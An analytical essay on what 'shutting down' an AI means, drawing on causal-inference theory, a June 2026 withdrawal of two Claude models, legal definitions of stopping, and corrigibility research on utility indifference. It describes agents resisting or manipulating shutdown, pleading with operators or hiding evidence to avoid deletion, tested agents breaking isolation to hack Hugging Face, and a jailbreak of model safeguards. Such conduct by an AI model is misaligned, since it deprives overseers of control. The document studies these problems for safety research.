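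Observing people without intervening gives yet another rate of heart disease. In the model, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other. So 12 per cent of the population have a medium total because only their HDL is high, and 32 per cent because only their LDL is high. The rate of heart disease among people with a medium total is therefore (12 × 0.1 + 32 × 0.8) / 44, or about 61 per cent. This rate is correct for those people, but it doesn't predict the effect of either drug.

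Spirtes and Scheines also give a version of the model in which the problem disappears for heart disease. The risk of heart disease is 10 per cent at a low total, 80 per cent at a high total, and 30 per cent at a medium total, whichever component is high. Version irrelevance holds, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But the model includes another disease, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of people with low HDL, and the effect of the same setting on that disease is ambiguous.

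This second version is a special case because the two mixtures carry exactly equal risks. Algorithms that infer causes from data usually assume that variables are independent only when the causal structure requires it, not because the numbers happen to cancel. This rules out the second version, so Spirtes and Scheines had to modify that assumption. Such equality sometimes has a good reason, as with tyre pressure. Without one, we shouldn't expect the states behind a total to be interchangeable.

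### Setting the total and nothing else

Pearl's reply on obesity was that do(X = x) sets X and leaves everything else intact. That is impossible when X is a total, because changing a total means changing at least one of its parts. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) explain that HDL is part of total cholesterol, not a cause of it. A standard causal model lets us set all its variables at once, so it would allow an LDL of 120, an HDL of 70 and a total of 180, even though LDL and HDL alone add up to 190. They therefore add constraints to the model, such as requiring the total to equal the sum of HDL, LDL and a third component, VLDL.

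Suppose a patient has an HDL of 50, an LDL of 130 and a VLDL of 20, for a total of 200. If we apply do(total = 180) and leave every other equation alone, the patient's diet still fixes the components at values that add up to 200, so no possible state of the patient satisfies the model. To get an answer, we have to disconnect at least one component from its usual causes. If we disconnect only LDL, it falls to 110, which is good for the arteries, but if we disconnect only HDL, it falls to 30, which is bad for them. If we disconnect all three, any combination that adds up to 180 satisfies the model.

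A constraint between variables makes an intervention ambiguous when it leaves several possibilities open. Beckers and colleagues also consider a model where it does not, which includes the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Once we disconnect the Celsius variable, setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104°F forces the Celsius one to 40°C, and the effect on heatstroke is definite. When several possibilities remain, the rule "change as little as possible" may not determine which one to use. For example, we can move a point on a page to a new horizontal position by sliding it sideways, sliding it along the line from the origin, or swinging it around the origin. The first movement preserves its height, the second its angle and the third its distance from the origin, so each is minimal in a different sense.

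Pearl's Lady Nature could lower a patient's total cholesterol without a drug or a diet, but she would still have to remove cholesterol of some particular kind. Pearl could answer, as he did for obesity, that the proper variable is the whole list of components. That is a good answer, but it means no longer treating the total as a cause.

We also have to decide which real actions count as do(X = x). *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) presents this problem as a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and he keeps trying until he gets the result she predicted.

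Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as a given intervention only when it produces what the model predicts for that intervention, every model that fits the observational data passes every experimental test. They also prove that four reasonable-looking requirements for matching actions to interventions together imply this circular reading. One way to avoid it is to require in advance that every action set its target independently of the target's usual causes. They show that an experiment can then refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease.

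Claims about off-switches can become circular in the same way. Suppose a company says that shutting down its agent leaves the records intact, but dismisses every shutdown that damaged them as "not a proper shutdown". No shutdown could then prove the company wrong. To make the claim testable, the company would have to state beforehand which actions count as a shutdown.

### Dong's conditions and remedies

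Dong proposes that an intervention on X is well-defined for studying Y if it meets two conditions. First, X must have a sufficiently definite effect on Y under ideal interventions that are at least conceivable. Second, researchers must be able to recover that effect, directly or indirectly, from the intervention they actually have. He calls this a sketch rather than a rigorous definition. Total cholesterol fails the first condition for studying heart disease, while an exercise programme used to study obesity may fail only the second.

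Conflicting results are a sign that something has failed, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Total cholesterol produces them because it combines components with different effects, so Dong's remedy is to replace it with those components. Adjusting for confounders won't help, because the misleading association does not come from confounding. Holding LDL fixed while changing the total won't help either, because that is an intervention on HDL. But Dong would not always choose the finest variables, since coarse ones are easier to measure and cover more cases, which may justify a little ambiguity.

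A variable can also have different effects in different settings. Two habitats with the same biodiversity may differ in how their species interact, and therefore in how stable they are. In such cases, Dong would keep the variable and compare habitats with similar interactions.

Sometimes people disagree about what a variable means. Dong's example is race, which some consider biological and others consider a matter of upbringing or ancestry. Changing someone's race would mean changing different things on each view. He would avoid such a variable unless someone can make it more precise, and he warns that the more precise version may no longer be what people wanted to know about.

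In the remaining case, the intervention is "ham-handed", meaning that it has side effects of its own, such as when someone cuts power to a whole rack to stop one agent. Researchers can keep X in this case. They may be able to measure the side effect separately and subtract it, or adjust for a variable on the path from the side effect to the outcome.

People can also disagree about which variable a shutdown changes. They may agree that "the AI" should be off but disagree about whether "the AI" means the running program or the trained model behind it, and more data would not settle that.

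### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

Causal abstraction is the study of when a model with coarse variables gives the same answers as a detailed model of the same system. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) build coarse models by grouping variables and then grouping their values. In one of their examples, a food scientist merges the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish into calories, counting 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. A dish with 90 grams of carbohydrate and one with 40 grams of fat then both count as 360 calories. Treating them as the same is harmless if the nutrients affect the diner's weight only through calories.

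In general, two detailed states may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. This requirement, called the abstract invariance condition, is close to version irrelevance but applies to a whole model rather than a single treatment. Total cholesterol violates it. Xia and Bareinboim note in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) that most earlier definitions of abstraction are not well-defined without the condition, although in practice it is hard to verify and often false.

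Xia and Bareinboim show how to define an intervention on a coarse variable even when the states it groups together have different effects. Their example is an invented insurance market with two cheap plans and one expensive plan. A claim has a 90 per cent chance of approval under one cheap plan and a 10 per cent chance under the other, so the effect of choosing "a cheap plan" is ambiguous. They treat the choice as a lottery between the two cheap plans, with odds that depend on the insurer. The more reputable insurer offers the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10, or 74 per cent. The other insurer's odds are reversed, so the chance is 26 per cent. They prove that, if coarse interventions are defined this way, one can construct a coarse model that agrees with the detailed one on every observational, interventional or counterfactual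 question that can be stated in the coarse variables.

Xia and Bareinboim choose the odds that already prevail, but the theorem does not show that these are the right odds. Other lotteries are possible and lead to other coarse models. In effect, the coarse intervention has a definite result because Xia and Bareinboim have specified the mix of versions.

The coarse model also needs an extra causal arrow, from the insurer to approval. In the detailed model, the insurer affects approval only through the plan. The coarse model records only whether the plan is "cheap" or "expensive", but the insurer also helps determine which cheap plan the customer has, and this affects approval. Xia and Bareinboim tested the importance of such arrows with neural networks trained on images of coloured digits, which they reduced to "light" or "dark". The network with the extra arrow became more accurate as the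 data grew, while the network without it failed to learn the correct answer.

A coarse model of shutdown that distinguishes only "on" from "off" would need a similar arrow from the reason for the shutdown (maintenance or an emergency) to the state of the records, even if the reason affects the records only through how the AI is stopped.

### Half of it is off

Averages raise the same problem as totals, and Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, gives an exact condition for when setting an average has a definite effect. Huang's subject is geographic data that agencies release as averages for zones such as counties. Each unit i in a zone has a weight wᵢ, and its outcome changes by βᵢ when its own X rises by 1. The units do not affect one another. Setting the average of X is well-defined if any two permitted ways of reaching the same average lead to the same average outcome. Huang proves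 that this holds exactly when there is a single number b such that

Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ

for every permitted pattern of changes s, where sᵢ is the change in unit i. In particular, a pattern that leaves the average of X alone must also leave the average outcome alone. If every pattern is permitted, the condition requires all the effects βᵢ to be equal. If the only permitted patterns shift every unit by the same amount, the condition always holds, and b is the weighted average of the effects.

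Consider two equally weighted units with effects of 1 and 3, an illustration that adapts one of Huang's.

| Change in unit 1 | Change in unit 2 | Change in average X | Change in average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −4 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

Lowering the average by 1 lowers the average outcome by 2 if we lower both units, by 3 if we lower only the second, and by 1 if we lower only the first. If we may also raise one unit while lowering the other, the average outcome could rise or fall.

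The same ambiguity affects an AI system that runs as several copies. Suppose one copy answers customers' emails and makes one serious error an hour, while another handles payments and makes three. "Half of it is off" could mean that the email copy is off, which leaves three errors an hour, or that the payments copy is off, which leaves one, or that both run at half speed, which leaves two if errors fall in proportion. With ten copies, there are 252 ways to switch off five.

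Considering only uniform shifts is less useful here than in geography, because a copy is usually either running or not. If an operator chose at random which copy to stop, the error rate would average two an hour, but no single shutdown would produce that rate. The copies may also affect one another. If they share a queue, the email copy may start handling payments when the other stops, and Huang's condition no longer applies.

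"All of it is off" is less ambiguous. In the cholesterol model, only the medium total covers more than one mixture, since a low total means both components are low. Similarly, there is only one way for every copy to be off, provided the operator knows about every copy and "off" means one thing for each.

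## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models: what a shutdown can consist of

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its newest model as two products. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Three days later Anthropic withdrew both products from all its customers, and nineteen days after that it brought Fable 5 back.

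Most people would say Anthropic shut the two models down. Enough about the episode is public to examine what the shutdown consisted of, and almost every part of it could have gone differently.

### From the order to the withdrawal

Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. According to media reports summarised by Nolan (2026), Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with senior officials, and fears of unauthorised Chinese access also influenced the government's decision. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could also find them.

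At 1 pm on Friday 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The written directive, which arrived at 5:21 pm, instead required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as the CADE Project noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). But Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

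Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model was still answering at 9:57 pm Eastern time, and the first failure came at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The error message recommended an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's withdrawal of the models went further than the directive required, whereas the usual worry is that a system will do less than it is ordered to. American customers lost Fable 5 although the directive didn't concern them. They would have kept it if Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, so the directive's effect on them depended on something it didn't mention.

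### What stopped and what did not

Customers lost access to both products, while Anthropic's other models kept running. Neither of the company's announcements mentions the weights, the stored parameters a model learns in training, but the weights almost certainly survived. Without them, Anthropic would have had to train a new model, which it could hardly have done in nineteen days.

Deleting the weights would also have broken Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. A retired Claude model is therefore in much the same condition as Fable 5 was in late June. Customers can't use it, but the company could run it again.

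The model probably kept running inside Anthropic too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that it had trained a new classifier during the suspension, and that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards. It would be hard to do all of this without running the model.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 had been offline for 15 days and might return within a week. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with cloud platforms such as Google Cloud to follow. On 30 June the same underlying model was available to some customers as Mythos 5 but to none as Fable 5, so there was no single answer to whether the model was on.

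The restored product was also slightly different. In over 99 per cent of cases, the new classifier blocks the technique that the Amazon researchers reported, but it also flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to Opus 4.8. The reason for the shutdown affected what was restored, since Anthropic would have had no reason to add this classifier if it had taken the models down for routine maintenance.

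### Six ways in which shutdowns differ

The June withdrawal was one version of shutdown among many. Other versions can differ from it in at least six respects.

| | Some possibilities | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders it, and why | An operator, a regulator, a court or an impostor; for maintenance or because of danger | The government, over foreign access; the company extended it to everyone |
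| When it comes in a task | Before, during or after | At whatever point each customer had reached |
| What is halted | A session, a process, all access, the hardware | All customer access to two products |
| What survives | Weights, memory, copies, delegated agents | Almost certainly the weights, and customers' own programs |
| Whether it can be reversed | Fully, partly or not at all | Yes, with a new classifier |
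| Whether the system first reaches a safe condition | An abrupt cut or an orderly stop | Anthropic called the step abrupt |

These features are not fully independent. For example, nobody can reverse a shutdown that destroys every copy of the weights. But many combinations are possible, and people would call most of them "switching the AI off".

*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), gives the most detailed account of how stopping works in practice. Perez argues that stopping is an arrangement of machines, rules and people, although the phrase "kill switch" makes it sound like a single mechanical act. His examples and data help fill in the table, although his subject is regulation rather than counterfactuals.

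### The escalator and the chemical plant

Perez's simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping the machine is generally safe. But an escalator can stop in more than one way. An emergency stop is immediate and can injure riders, so escalators may make ordinary halts with a "glide stop", which slows the steps gently over about a metre and a half.

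A chemical plant is different because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power may cause the explosion or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent, so trained staff bring the plant down in a set order. Standards for industrial machinery similarly distinguish between removing power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

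Whether a shutdown is safe also depends on when it takes effect. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing".

A machine can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held by hand brakes and air brakes. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. This left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people. The train was stationary both before the fire and just after it, but an engine was maintaining its brake pressure only before the fire.

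An AI model that answers questions is more like the escalator, while an agent halfway through paying suppliers or reorganising a database is more like the plant. As Perez points out, a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop requires dealing with each.

### Where the halt takes effect

Much of the difficulty arises because an agent is more than a model. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, the program's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply.

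Each intervention leaves something running or unfinished. If the model stops producing output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the program loses access to one tool, it may retry or use another. Someone can restart the program on a different server. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. No intervention at any of the six places recalls a message, reverses a payment or restores a record the agent has already changed.

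In June, Anthropic cut off access to the model but did not stop its customers' programs, many of which would have been running on the customers' own machines. A customer whose agent used Fable 5 could follow the advice in the error message, switch to Opus 4.8 and continue the same task. For that customer, the AI was off if "the AI" means the model, but if it means the agent doing the work, it may have been off for only a few minutes.

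Shutdown becomes more complicated when several agents work together. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, so it could not have switched off the agents responsible. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

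What a company keeps after a shutdown can matter more than the activity it stops. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete data it had collected improperly and any models trained on that data. If the company had only stopped collecting photos, it would still have had the face-recognition technology it had built from them. Perez notes that outsiders can't easily verify such a deletion, because weights are quick to copy, so the order relies on the company's sworn statement.

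A shutdown may not be ordered by the system's owner, or by anyone. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, but also deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. Researchers have proposed chips that keep working only if someone regularly renews their authorisation. A system running on such chips would stop when the authorisation lapsed, without anyone ordering it to.

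### What the law means by stopping

Legislators have worded some of these distinctions differently. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

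The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to be able to carry out four separate measures.

| | What halts | Safe condition | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The high-risk system | A "safe state", which the Act does not define | Not specified |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and all derivatives the developer controls | Not specified, but the developer must consider disruption to critical infrastructure | Not specified |
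| Korean Act | The operation of the technology and its provision as an external service | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The model's output, access to it, a pattern of use, or the whole system | Not specified, but moving to a backup system is an option to consider | Weights and monitoring data |

These definitions would classify the June withdrawal differently, though no court or regulator has applied them to it. It would count as terminating access under the Kill Switch bill. It would not have been a full shutdown under SB 1047 if Anthropic was still running the models internally. It ended the external service that the Korean definition mentions, but perhaps not the operation of the technology. If someone had stopped a high-risk system in the same way, it would be unclear whether the system had reached the EU's "safe state". If the system had been halfway through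 a customer's payment run, for example, the answer would depend on what the customer's program did next.

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement concerning a stop, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The others apply to a service or its use. None of the forty specifies the order in which the steps of a shutdown should happen, and none gives a full account of what must be preserved or when the system may restart. (A Chinese measure does require providers that stop a service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records.)

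Perez acknowledges that the survey probably omits some relevant instruments. It also excludes laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, some of which provide for halting a dangerous vehicle. Still, someone trying to learn what "shut down" means would find little about the off-state in the laws written specifically for AI.

### What the incident record can tell us

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules set in advance and his own judgement, and removed 187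 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the other 241, companies or other private institutions withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off within the system worked in the remaining 32.

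The 80 per cent figure depends on what counts as a stop. Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. When a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but he classifies the incident as having no stop. This is reasonable if the question is whether anyone interrupted the harm, but someone asking whether the robot was switched off would count it as a stop.

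In 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but not available at the time. Perez judged that in 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. For systems acting with substantial autonomy, however, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop, the behaviour that the shutdown problem is mainly about.

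These figures have several weaknesses. The two models' answers about what stopped the system matched in 80 per cent of incidents, but their answers about feasibility matched in only 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 cases where the answers matched, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. The finding about legal authority also depends on a rule that counts harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. If the 78 disputed cases settled by this rule were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 to 68 per cent. A shutdown that quietly prevents harm is also unlikely to be reported as an incident.

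The breakdown of the 241 stops gives a version mix only for the first row of the list, who orders the shutdown. It covers shutdowns during publicly reported harms and may not apply to a future emergency involving an autonomous agent. Perez's categories also don't record whether weights survived or tasks were left unfinished.

### Three outcomes

Under VanderWeele's definition, an intervention is well-defined only relative to an outcome, so we can ask which differences between shutdowns matter for which outcomes. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database while answering questions from staff. By 1 July it has moved half the records, and at a steady pace it would finish the rest by 31 December. An order to stop arrives when it is partway through a small batch. The numbers below are illustrative, and we assume that nobody else takes over the work except where noted in the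 table.

| Version of shutdown | The model's answers in the hour after it stops | The current batch | Records moved by 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once, restarts after a month | None | Damaged | 92% |
| Finishes the batch, restarts after a month | None | Intact | 92% |
| Stops at once, weights and memory deleted | None | Damaged | 50% |
| Finishes the batch, weights and memory deleted | None | Intact | 50% |
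| Stops at once, delegated agents continue at half speed | None | Damaged | 75% |
| Model withdrawn, program switches to another model | None | Intact if the new model completes it | Up to 100% |

The model gives no answers in the next hour under any version of the shutdown, so version irrelevance holds for the number of answers, and "the model is shut down" is specific enough. But this is almost true by definition, because a model that is off doesn't answer questions. It also requires that the shutdown cover every session and that the hour start when the shutdown is complete, since Fable 5 was still answering its users in the hour after the government's directive arrived.

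The immediate damage to the half-finished batch depends on whether the agent reaches a safe stopping point before it is stopped. Deleting the weights doesn't change that damage, although deleting the agent's memory could make repairs harder if only the agent had kept track of which records it had moved. If the order arrived between batches, all the versions of shutdown would leave the records intact. But a company that runs a hundred such agents can't count on that timing, and one agent in the middle of a batch makes the intervention ambiguous for the whole group.

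Progress by the end of the year depends on almost the opposite features. Whether the agent finished its batch hardly affects the total, but the total can change by tens of percentage points depending on whether the agent can restart, whether its delegated agents continue and whether another model takes over. This is mostly ambiguity about realisation, so a cleaner way of triggering the shutdown would not remove it.

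No single level of detail therefore makes "shut down" precise enough for every question. "It finished its batch and stopped" settles what happens to the batch but not the year's total, while "its weights and memory were deleted and nothing took over its work" settles the total but not the batch. The difference in the year's total matters most to an agent with a long-term goal. An operator might log a month's pause and a permanent deletion under the same heading, but an agent that wanted the records moved by December would get 92 per cent of them moved with the pause and 50 per cent with the deletion.

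## Utility indifference: compensating an agent for being shut down

An agent with a long-term goal, such as moving a company's records by December, has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. One of the first proposals for removing that reason was to compensate the agent so that it expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. The compensation has to match what the agent would lose, which depends on what kind of shutdown the button triggers.

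### Armstrong's correction

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person holding a detonator who will blow up the AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the detonator, or of the person, before defecting. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to take control first. Programmers can't set the two values equal by hand because they don't know how much the AI values defection, so Armstrong proposes taking that value from the AI's own calculations.

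Let u be the AI's utility function, and let X be an event that sets off the detonator if it turns out one way (X = 1) and not if it turns out the other (X = 0). Group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within a group, let U(E₁) be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U(E₀) the average where X = 0. The new utility function v equals u wherever X = 0, and wherever X = 1 it is

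v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The two halves of the group now have the same average, so the AI is indifferent to how likely the explosion is. But every world with X = 1 receives the same correction, so if the AI preferred a detonator that misfires to one that works, it still does, by the same amount.

Armstrong recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome probabilities nobody can shift. One reason is that the AI might otherwise work out in advance that one outcome is impossible. The worlds with that outcome would then have a total probability of zero, so averaging over them would mean dividing zero by zero, and the compensation would be undefined.

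### One utility function for each case

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adapted this idea to a shutdown button. In the paper's model, an agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The agent has one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down.

They first consider a fixed reward for shutting down after the button is pressed. They prove that if the reward is too low, the agent will give something up to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will give something up to cause one, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm its programmers. Even a reward that made the agent indifferent at first would soon stop doing so as its circumstances changed. If the agent won the lottery, for example, it would have more to lose from a shutdown, and the same reward would be too low.

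So they make the reward depend on what the agent does. If a₁ is the first action, o the observation, a₂ the second action and Press the set of observations that reveal a press, then

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o is not in Press,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is in Press,

where the correction is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | O ∉ Press; a₁] − E[U_S | O ∈ Press; a₁].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from a press. Both terms are conditional expectations, as the vertical bar indicates, so the correction conditions on the press rather than intervening on it. It averages over the situations in which a press would actually occur, including whatever else tends to be true in them. The agent computes a separate correction for each first action it considers.

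Once someone has pressed the button, f(a₁) is a constant that the second action can't change, so the agent follows U_S and shuts down. Before that, the expected utility of any action a₁ is E[U_N | O ∉ Press; a₁]. The agent therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press the button, and it won't give up any of this expected utility, however little, to change the probability of a press.

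The agent also won't give up anything to stay capable of shutting down. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent won't do the little extra work needed to make the machines halt when someone presses the button, however severely U_S penalizes runaway machinery. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, traces this to the minus sign in the correction, which makes the agent expect more compensation the worse things would go after a press.

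### Managing the news

Conditioning on the press can also give the agent a reason to manipulate the button. Suppose that U_N is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected utility given no press is then 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads any more likely.

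On a larger scale, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button. Arbital describes a related design that treats the probability of a press as fixed at 25 per cent. That agent would act as if it could give itself a 75 per cent chance of winning a lottery by buying a ticket and promising to press the button if the ticket lost.

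Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, but leave the details to others.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a proposal of this kind, which they credit to Jessica Taylor and call causal indifference. If H is the human's instruction, with 0 meaning "shut down", the agent maximises

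E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N and R_S play the parts of U_N and U_S. This removes the reason to build the arm, because if we intervene to keep the button unpressed, the coin still lands tails half the time. The agent also has a reason to stay capable of shutting down, because the second term counts a shutdown instruction at full weight and has no minus sign.

Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience also uses the do-operator, requiring that the agent be certain to shut down under do(H = 0). They explicitly invoke consistency to prove that the agent will also shut down when a human gives the instruction in the ordinary way. This step is valid for the only outcome they need, which is whether the agent and its subagents are off, but it would not be valid for the state of the records.

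Neither kind of indifference prevents all manipulation. Carey and Everitt construct a case where manipulating the human raises the agent's normal reward and makes the human less likely to request a shutdown when one is needed. Both kinds of agent manipulate the human for the reward, not to avoid the instruction, and the human ends up worse off than if the agent had shut down.

### A pause and a deletion

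None of these proposals distinguishes one kind of shutdown from another. Suppose the agent's utility is 10 if nobody presses the button, 6 if someone presses it and the operators then pause the agent, and 0 if they delete the agent instead.

Armstrong's proposal should produce such a ranking, because the agent keeps its original utility function after the event, and a paused agent can finish moving the records later. In Soares and colleagues' proposal, the designers could avoid the ranking by choosing a U_S that gives every shutdown the same score. Version irrelevance would then hold by stipulation. But this U_S would score a stop that corrupts the database as highly as an orderly one. A U_S that penalizes runaway machinery has to rank some shutdowns above others.

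If pauses and deletions are equally likely, a press is worth 3 on average, and a fixed correction of 7 raises that to 10, the value of being left alone. The agent is then indifferent to a press, but it still prefers a pause, now worth 13, to a deletion, now worth 7. Suppose the agent can raise the chance of a pause to 0.9, for instance by persuading the operators that deletion would be wasteful. A press is then worth 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 7 = 12.4, so the agent has a reason to cause one. If it learned instead that nine presses in ten would end in deletion, a press would be worth 7.6, and the agent would have a reason to prevent one.

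Soares and colleagues' correction doesn't have this flaw. The agent recomputes it for each first action, so the agent gains nothing by persuading the operators in advance. If an action raises the chance of a pause to 0.9, a press is worth 5.4 before correction, so the correction falls from 7 to 4.6 and the total is still 10.

| | Press, then pause | Press, then deletion | Press, even odds | Press, 90% chance of a pause |
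|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Fixed correction of 7 | 13 | 7 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Recomputed, even odds | 13 | 7 | 10 | – |
| Recomputed, 90% chance of a pause | 10.6 | 4.6 | – | 10 |
| One correction per version | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In both recomputed rows, a pause is still worth 6 more than a deletion, which matters if the operators choose between them after the agent's correction is fixed. Once someone has pressed the button, an agent that can still raise the chance of a pause from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 2.4 by doing so. It would shut down as ordered, but first it might plead with the operators or hide evidence that would make them choose deletion.

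*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the timing explicit. Its example is a robot whose first job is to hand out wristbands to adults at a concert and whose second is to sell drinks to people who wear them. If the robot maximises the sum of its rewards from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, which earns about 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. The paper's method gives the robot a corrective reward when it changes jobs, equal to what it could still have earned under the old reward minus what it expects to earn under the new one. The robot then does the first job as if the second didn't exist.

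The payment is calculated from the history just after the change, and an agent that receives it provably maximises the old reward before that moment and the new one afterwards. If the change is a shutdown, the payment reflects whatever the agent can already tell at that moment about the kind of shutdown. The payment is 4 if the order is "pause" and 10 if it is "delete". But if the order is only "shut down" and the operators decide the rest an hour later, the payment is based on the average, and the agent still prefers a pause.

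Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's behaviour can change its probability. A button press might be unriggable, for example because chance determines it, even if the choice between a pause and a deletion remains riggable.

### Which presses to average over

Conditioning on a press and intervening on it can give different odds of a pause. Suppose something is wrong with the agent in 10 per cent of hours. In 90 per cent of those hours, operators press the button and then delete the agent. In 10 per cent of the other hours, they press it for maintenance and then pause the agent. Each cause accounts for 9 presses in every 100 hours, so if we condition on a press, pauses and deletions are equally likely and the correction is 7.

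If we instead imagine setting the button to "pressed" in a random hour, nothing is wrong in 90 per cent of cases, and the operators would pause the agent. The correction is then only 4.6. An agent given this amount would get 7.6 on average from real presses, and would try to prevent them. A correction therefore has to condition on the press to match real presses, even though conditioning leads the agent to manage the news.

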